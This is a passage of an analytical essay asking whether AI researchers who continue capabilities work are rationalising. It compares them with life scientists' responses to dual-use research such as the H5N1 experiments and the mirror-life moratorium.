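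The evidence for the decline is stronger than the evidence that teaching caused it. Cech found that students' concern for public welfare was related to how much they thought their programmes emphasised it, but students who already care about ethics may notice it more in lectures. UNC Charlotte points out that students' beliefs about public welfare varied little between the four schools, even though the schools differed in how strongly they emphasised these subjects. Students may also become less idealistic as they approach the job market, whatever they study.

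Cech and Bandura use "disengagement" in different senses. In Bandura's theory, people keep their moral standards but avoid applying them, whereas the students Cech studied came to regard the public's welfare as less important. An engineer who no longer considers the public her concern doesn't need an excuse to ignore it. The remedies would also differ, because reminding people of their standards may help if they have stopped applying them but will do little if they have given them up.

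Many of the students Cech followed could now be senior engineers. They aren't necessarily typical of AI researchers, who often studied computer science or mathematics instead. People who join a frontier developer because they fear extinction may also have started with much more concern for the public than the average engineering student.

### When the diagnosis assumes the answer

People who call someone morally disengaged normally assume that she is doing something wrong. Bandura could safely assume this because he wrote about massacres and the arms trade. Moore and colleagues define unethical behaviour as directly harming someone or breaking widely accepted moral norms. They measured misconduct among employees using seven acts that hardly anyone would defend, such as falsifying receipts and damaging an employer's property. To choose them, they had 29 people with graduate-level management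 training rate 26 kinds of bad behaviour at work, and kept the seven rated most unethical.

Capabilities work is different because thoughtful people disagree about whether it is wrong. A psychologist could still fit most of the reasons AI researchers give for continuing into Bandura's list, without checking whether any of them was true. "AI will cure diseases" would be moral justification, "our rivals are more reckless" would be advantageous comparison, and "I'm one of thousands" would be diffusion of responsibility.

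Good reasons can take the same form as excuses. A surgeon justifies cutting a patient open by the purpose of the operation, and she is usually right. Carlsmith hopes his work at Anthropic will make a catastrophe less likely. If it does, he made a good decision, and if it doesn't, he made a mistake and needs better evidence about the effects of his work, but neither outcome would show that he had morally disengaged.

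Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. A researcher who sincerely believes that her employer is more careful than its rivals, but has never compared their precautions, could therefore be to blame for not checking.

Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Disengagement* defines moral disengagement as convincing ourselves that actions which violate our own standards are permissible. Critics of AI researchers can therefore partly avoid deciding whether capabilities work is wrong by considering whether a researcher's own principles forbid it. They could ask her whether a chemical company may run a plant that has a 10% chance of killing everyone in the city. If she says no, she needs to explain why her own company may take a similar risk with everyone on Earth. She may have an explanation, for example that a worse company would otherwise build a more dangerous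 system.

Moral disengagement also requires a researcher to see some conflict between her work and her principles. In a conceptual model of work that conflicts with personal morality, Janardhanan treats moral outrage as another possible response. Which response follows may depend on the person's self-interest and the example set by her leaders, among other things.

People can also apply the label one-sidedly. Suppose a worried engineer resigns, knowing that a careless colleague will take over her safety checks, and tells herself that he is responsible for whatever happens next. This is also displacement of responsibility, but probably few critics of AI companies would call it that.

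### Telling reasoning from rationalisation

There is still good reason to suspect that some researchers rationalise. Bandura warns that long-term costs and benefits are so uncertain that people can bend their predictions towards what they already want to do. He was discussing violence, where people who favour force can come to see an enemy as more threatening. An engineer who enjoys her work and owns shares in her company could similarly be inclined to see its rivals as reckless. Even if they are, she might believe it for the wrong reasons.

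One way to test whether a stated reason is someone's real reason is to see whether they change their mind when the facts behind it change. The invented researcher's calculation favoured staying because a replacement would do nearly all of her work. If she learns that a replacement would do only half of it, the same calculation favours leaving. If she was relying on the calculation, she would now prepare to leave or dispute the new figure on grounds she would have accepted before. If she drops the calculation and says she stays because AI will cure cancer, the calculation probably wasn't what kept her there.

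A researcher who changes her reasons for staying at a company doesn't thereby prove that she is morally disengaged, because she may have had several reasons from the beginning. Survey designers would do better to ask researchers in advance to list their reasons, say how much each one matters, and name a fact that would make them leave. A company's safety commitments, its rivals' precautions and its lead over them can all change within a year, so events would soon test many researchers' answers.

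Experimenters could also show half of a company's capabilities staff accurate evidence of a rival's strong precautions and the other half accurate evidence of its failures, then ask everyone whether their own work is still justified. People who continue only because rivals are reckless should be less confident after reading about the precautions. If employees are no less confident but outside researchers with no stake in the company are, self-interest is a plausible explanation. Another is that employees already know more about the rival and so have less reason to change their minds.

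Moore's questionnaire could help because it covers everyday misconduct, such as spreading rumours, and opinions about that don't depend on any fact about AI. If researchers who excuse such misconduct are also much more likely to say that someone else would build dangerous AI anyway, that would suggest that some of them use the argument as an excuse. A questionnaire about AI that scored agreement with that argument as disengagement would be less useful, since the argument may be correct. Even the general questionnaire couldn't show which individuals were rationalising, and some of the correlation might come from people who agree with almost any statement.

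The dates when employees' shares vest offer another test. A researcher's view of whether her work reduces risk shouldn't depend on whether her shares vest this month or next. If employees' confidence that their work reduces risk regularly fell soon after a large block of shares vested, money had probably been sustaining it. The survey would have to include people who left after vesting, or it would miss those whose views had changed the most.

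## Life scientists' views on dual-use research

Many university biologists give the same reasons for continuing dangerous experiments as engineers at AI companies give for continuing their work, though few of the biologists would lose a lot of money by stopping. In 2012, two research groups published papers on how they had changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. H5N1 can kill people but rarely passes from one person to another. Knowing which mutations would let it spread easily between people could help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain early, but it could also help someone make one on purpose. The altered virus might also escape from a laboratory by accident.

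Dual-use research is done for a good purpose, but someone could also use its results to cause serious harm. Biologists who do such research are a useful comparison with AI researchers because they too face calls to limit their own work to prevent a harm that is unlikely but could be catastrophic. They have argued about such limits since the early 2000s, and at least one survey has asked them what they had already changed in their own research, which surveys of AI researchers seldom do.

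### What biologists said in seminars

In *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences*, Dando and Rappert (2005) describe 25 seminars they held between October 2004 and May 2005, all but one in the UK. They had found in earlier interviews that British academics knew little about dual-use problems, so they expected many people to misunderstand or dismiss a questionnaire. Instead, they presented real cases to university life science departments and asked the audience, usually fewer than 40 people, what the scientists involved should have done.

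In one Australian experiment, researchers altered the mousepox virus and unexpectedly made it far more dangerous to mice, which raised the worry that someone could do the same to a virus that infects people. Specialists in biological weapons knew the experiment well, but Dando and Rappert write that it would be "extremely unusual" for more than 10% of an audience to have heard of it.

Participants often argued that it was pointless to ask whether scientists should do an experiment, because somebody would do it eventually. One participant said of Eckard Wimmer, whose team had built a polio virus from scratch, that "if Wimmer hadn't done it someone else would have done it". Another compared holding back an idea to "trying to stop the sun rising tomorrow morning". Dando and Rappert had not expected to hear this so often. They had planned to use the recreation of the 1918 flu virus to find out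 where people would draw a line, but dropped the plan because participants saw no point in drawing one.

Dando and Rappert challenged this belief by pointing out that governments choose which research to fund. The United States had recently spent heavily on defences against likely biological weapons, while many tropical diseases received little money. If funding decides what scientists study, some discoveries may not be made for decades. Participants mostly fell silent when Dando and Rappert raised this directly, but discussed it more readily if someone in the room had already brought up funding.

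Some participants said that withholding results was pointless because the knowledge would spread anyway. Others said that publishing was safe because a printed article rarely contains enough detail to repeat the work. Each claim may be true of some experiments, but the two are hard to reconcile when made about the same experiment. Both also conveniently lead to the conclusion that scientists need no new restrictions.

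Participants also made better arguments, such as that someone who knows how a virus could become more dangerous can start work on a vaccine, and that a review committee would delay honest researchers without stopping a terrorist. But they admitted that they needed publicity to win grants, and when a seminar leader suggested that the rule was now "publicise or perish", the audience agreed. One participant said of the mousepox team that "they know they probably shouldn't" publish, but would probably do so after putting in so much work. These comments suggest that academic scientists can have a strong personal interest in risky work even if they own no shares.

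The seminars can't show how many biologists held each view, because Dando and Rappert recorded group discussions rather than questioning people individually. Confident speakers may also have discouraged others from disagreeing. But the lack of awareness extended beyond these audiences. The series grew to ninety seminars in its initial phase, according to IDSA (2024), an Indian defence research institute. Dando writes in a CV on the website of WFCC, a federation of microbe collections, that he and his colleagues eventually reached more than 2,500 people in 13 countries and that, with few exceptions, practising life scientists had hardly thought about dual use.

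### Scientists who had already changed their work

In 2007, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) and the US National Research Council sent a questionnaire to some AAAS members whose research was mainly in the life sciences. The National Academy of Sciences' press release, *Survey samples life scientists' views on 'dual use' research and bioterrorism* (2009), calls the results some of the first empirical data on what American life scientists thought about the misuse of their research.

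Respondents saw a potential but not overwhelming risk of a bioterrorist attack within five years, and thought an attack was more likely outside the United States than inside it. Most didn't think dual-use knowledge, tools or techniques were likely to help anyone carry out an attack in that time.

Even so, some respondents had already abandoned research projects, ended collaborations or withheld results because they were worried about misuse, although no rule required it. More had done so than the report's committee expected. Scientists took most of these precautions early, while designing a study, choosing partners or first discussing results, so a journal editor would never have known about them.

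These reports describe what people did rather than what they intended, and they differ from the usual pattern among AI researchers, many of whom say the risk is high and continue their work. One explanation is that the biologists who changed their work were a worried minority and most of their colleagues were fairly calm. Another is that they gave up less by being cautious. A biologist who drops one experiment still has a laboratory and other questions to study, whereas an engineer who won't help train her company's next model may have nothing else to do there.

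The committee warned that the response rate was too low to generalise safely to all American life scientists. This particularly affects the finding about changed conduct, because someone who has cancelled an experiment over fears of misuse has more reason to answer a questionnaire on the subject than someone who has never thought about it. Respondents also judged their own motives, as in Doteveryone's survey of technology workers.

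The changes were not all necessarily good. A few respondents commented on foreigners as possible security risks, and the committee feared that some had ended collaborations for this reason. Ronald Atlas, who chaired the committee, said the changes might show a responsible profession or one that was overreacting. Counting refusals would credit a biologist with preventing harm even if she had only excluded a harmless foreign student. A count of AI researchers who refuse work would have a similar problem, since some refusals might make nobody safer.

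Most respondents wanted their professional societies to adopt a code of conduct and supported compulsory training in dual-use issues, but only a minority supported more federal oversight. Among possible government restrictions, respondents preferred certifying researchers and controlling who could obtain dangerous organisms to any control over scientific knowledge. Machine learning researchers may be somewhat more open to limits on publication, since most of those surveyed in 2019 supported pre-publication review, although only as a discussion among colleagues.

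The survey also found that people can't easily recognise which research is dangerous. A US advisory board had listed seven categories of research of concern, such as work that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a pathogen spread. Fewer than half of the respondents who said they did dual-use research thought it fell into any of these categories. Either the list was too narrow or respondents were using "dual use" very loosely. In either case, a rule based on the list would have missed much of the work that worried them.

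### Attitudes to regulation after the bird flu papers

The H5N1 papers drew attention to dual-use research. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for about a year, and the US advisory board at one point recommended that the papers leave out key details of the methods. The Dutch government applied export control law to the paper by Ron Fouchier, who led one of the teams. Engel-Glatter and Ienca write in *Life scientists’ views and perspectives on the regulation of dual-use research* that nobody had previously used this law to control the publication of a scientific paper.

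Engel-Glatter interviewed 19 scientists in Switzerland between October 2012 and February 2013, during this dispute. They worked in microbiology, virology or cell biology, and ranged from doctoral students to full professors. All of them knew about the debate, but almost none had considered how someone might misuse their own research.

Most had a fair reason for this. They worked on mild pathogens or ones that don't infect people, and none of their projects met the official definition of dual-use research of concern. But they may also have taken too much reassurance from the definition. One interviewee realised only during the conversation that their work could be misused. Many AI researchers may similarly follow the extinction debate closely without asking whether it applies to their own projects.

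All the life scientists considered freedom of research a core value, and one insisted that "you just cannot stop science". Most still favoured some kind of regulation, preferably by scientific institutions, though many also wanted an independent national board that would include ethicists, security experts and members of the public. They doubted that rules would work. One asked whether a university would dismiss a professor who might win a Nobel Prize, and pointed out that a ban in one country wouldn't stop the same research elsewhere. Most opposed omitting the methods from the H5N1 papers, because a competent virologist could work them out.

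The scientists interviewed disagreed about responsibility. The most common view was that scientists are not responsible for what other people later do with their results, and one interviewee compared them to the inventors of cars, who aren't to blame for road deaths. Another said, "If one day something goes wrong, it would clearly be my responsibility." The same person was happy for funders to ask applicants about the ethics of their projects, because answering would return some responsibility to the scientist. An AI company could similarly ask engineers to write down the dangers of a project before it begins, although most authors spent little time on the impact statements that NeurIPS required.

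Support for regulation may have been higher in this group than among American biologists because its members worked with microbes and had just watched a public controversy. Engel-Glatter and Ienca cite an earlier study of British scientists who worked with dangerous organisms covered by anti-terrorism law. Most of those scientists also thought regulation was worth considering, especially closer screening of laboratory staff.

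All these studies predate the COVID-19 pandemic, which led to a long public argument about whether the virus came from a lab. Biologists today are probably much more aware of laboratory accidents, and may also be more defensive about them.

### Mirror life

More recently, scientists gave up a whole line of research involving mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but living things almost always use only one. Their proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, for example, while most of their important sugars are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one, but chemists have built some of the parts, including enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material, as a United Nations panel quoted by Science Focus pointed out in March 2026.

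A mirror bacterium could be dangerous because living things recognise molecules partly by shape. Immune systems might fail to detect it, the viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it, and most antibiotics would have little or no effect on it. It would find less food than an ordinary bacterium, but perhaps enough to spread through soil and water and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

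Scientists had raised the possibility in 1992, but funders and researchers still found the idea attractive. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that wanted to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). The synthetic biologists Kate Adamala and John Glass had begun work on a mirror cell at around the same time. In December 2024, they and 36 other scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe. A 299-page technical report set out their reasons.

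Adamala and Glass, in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, describe themselves as passionate defenders of free research who don't call for bans lightly. Several other signatories had also regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Their judgement is more credible because they had little to gain professionally from finding their project too dangerous.

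They wanted some work on mirror molecules to continue, such as studies of how the immune system reacts to them, because it would help people understand the danger. The table shows how the agreement developed and who, if anyone, is bound by each step.

| Date | Who acted | What they asked for or decided | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 38 scientists | No creation of mirror organisms without compelling evidence of safety | Nobody |
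| February 2025 | Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers, after a meeting at Asilomar in California | No creation unless research convincingly shows that there are no severe risks | Nobody |
| By February 2026 | Several US funders | No money for research aimed at creating mirror life | Their grant holders |
| By February 2026 | UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | A precautionary global moratorium | Nobody |
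| March 2026 | The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | A global forum to develop rules | Nobody |
| July 2026 | The US government | No federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms | Federally funded researchers and institutions |

The American rule is the strictest, though it is part of a broader policy. ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means work that could make an organism more harmful, and a footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that institutions must check all their life science research against the new criteria, including projects that nobody had considered risky. Institutions that break the rules can lose their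 funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. CITI Program, a provider of research training, points out that the policy is not a general ban on privately funded work, and that such a ban would require further legislation.

Some scientists think the warning about mirror life went too far or came too soon. Ting Zhu, a biochemist at Westlake University in China who works on mirror-image molecules, supported a cautious approach but told Chemistry World that he didn't expect anyone to make a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future (*Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts*). By April 2026, he and others were arguing that it was premature to call for a broad moratorium on early-stage research, according to MIT Technology Review's *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Perrin, an immunologist, objected that the report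 included too little about how the immune system might respond and which drugs might still work, according to AAI (2025), an association of immunologists.

Others think the response has been too weak. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed an immediate moratorium. He considers it a simple request that nobody do research leading directly to mirror life. Deciding what to do about earlier steps is harder. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would make it much easier to produce mirror molecules for medicine, but it would also bring a mirror bacterium closer. Fady would prefer that nobody built a mirror ribosome, though he could accept one that never went into a cell.

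Scientists met again in Singapore in late September 2026 to discuss possible rules on mirror life. By October, there was still no binding global ban on creating it, and scientists had not agreed on which earlier steps to restrict. People involved in the Asilomar appeal said in a statement published by Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist whose long-term goal was to create mirror life. They warned that voluntary restraint wouldn't be enough once the technology existed, because it would then be hard to stop someone who wanted to cause harm.

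### How far the comparison extends to AI

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge inspired partly by what it calls the mirror life moratorium. The case weakens a common argument, made by participants in Dando and Rappert's seminars, that if one scientist held back, another would soon take over. Nobody is known to have taken over work on the mirror cell from the people who abandoned it. This is only a weak test, since fewer than two years have passed and the work would probably take at least ten. But it shows that scientists can abandon a goal when the leading researchers turn against it and funders agree with them.

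Whether AI researchers could do the same depends first on how much they would have to give up. Adamala and Glass can still build synthetic cells from ordinary molecules, which is most of their field, and the H5N1 experiments were a small part of virology. But at a frontier AI developer, the work that worries people is the company's main business. O'Callahan resigned from DeepMind because avoiding one experiment would not have satisfied his conscience. The two cases would be more alike if Newport is right that companies could stop developing the most dangerous AI agents without losing much revenue.

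The expected benefits differ even more. Mirror bacteria have, by most accounts, no substantial potential benefits (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and the 38 scientists thought people could make the same useful molecules in other ways. This made agreement relatively easy. There is no such agreement about mirror ribosomes, which could help produce valuable drugs. More than 20 approved medicines already contain at least one right-handed amino acid, so companies have good reason to want cheaper ways of making such molecules. AI capabilities work is more like work on mirror ribosomes than work on mirror bacteria, because the people doing it expect large profits and large benefits to the public.

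Funders also have much more power over biologists than over AI developers. If a few public agencies won't fund an experiment, most university laboratories can't do it. Frontier AI developers get their money from investors and customers, who generally want more capable models, so a government that wanted to stop a training run would usually have to regulate the company directly. Similarly, the US government would need new legislation to stop privately funded work on mirror life.

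The number of people who must agree is harder to compare between the two fields. In synthetic biology, a few dozen respected scientists could change the direction of research because few people had the skill to work towards mirror life and none was close to creating it. More than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", but their companies kept training models, which the statement allowed. Even in biology, a small group isn't enough if one laboratory elsewhere disagrees. Ruslan Medzhitov, a co-author of the mirror life report, told AAI that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed".

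Biologists also acted while the danger was still remote. In 2024, they estimated that mirror life was at least a decade away, so nobody who stopped had to watch a rival create it first. AI companies release competing models within months of one another, so an engineer who leaves rather than build a system may soon see another company announce it. This difference may narrow. According to The Straits Times, Dario Amodei has argued that a sufficiently powerful AI model could greatly shorten the time needed to create a mirror bacterium.

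Oversight may affect what researchers think about as well as what they do. Every scientist in Engel-Glatter's study had considered biosafety, the prevention of accidents, but few had considered how someone might misuse their own work. Engel-Glatter and Ienca attribute this partly to Switzerland's strict biosafety rules. Biologists there have to think about accidents to get permission to work, but nothing requires them to think about misuse. Engineers at frontier AI developers may likewise think hard about the risks their company makes them check and very little about others.

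Awareness of the risk is the only difference between the two groups that reflects worse on AI researchers. Many biologists in 2005 had never heard of the dual-use problem, so a seminar might have changed what they did. Few staff at frontier AI developers could now claim not to know about the risk, because they have heard their own chief executives discuss extinction. Explaining the danger again is unlikely to change much.

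The dispute over gain-of-function research may be a better guide to AI than mirror life, because many virologists believe their dangerous experiments could save lives. They agreed to pause the experiments for about a year in 2012 and then resumed them. When the US government paused funding for some of the work in 2014, some scientists supported the decision and others protested that it would leave the world less prepared for a pandemic. Infectious disease and biosafety experts raised the same objection to the 2026 policy, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). If AI researchers resemble these virologists, many more would accept a fixed-length pause than would give up capabilities work altogether.
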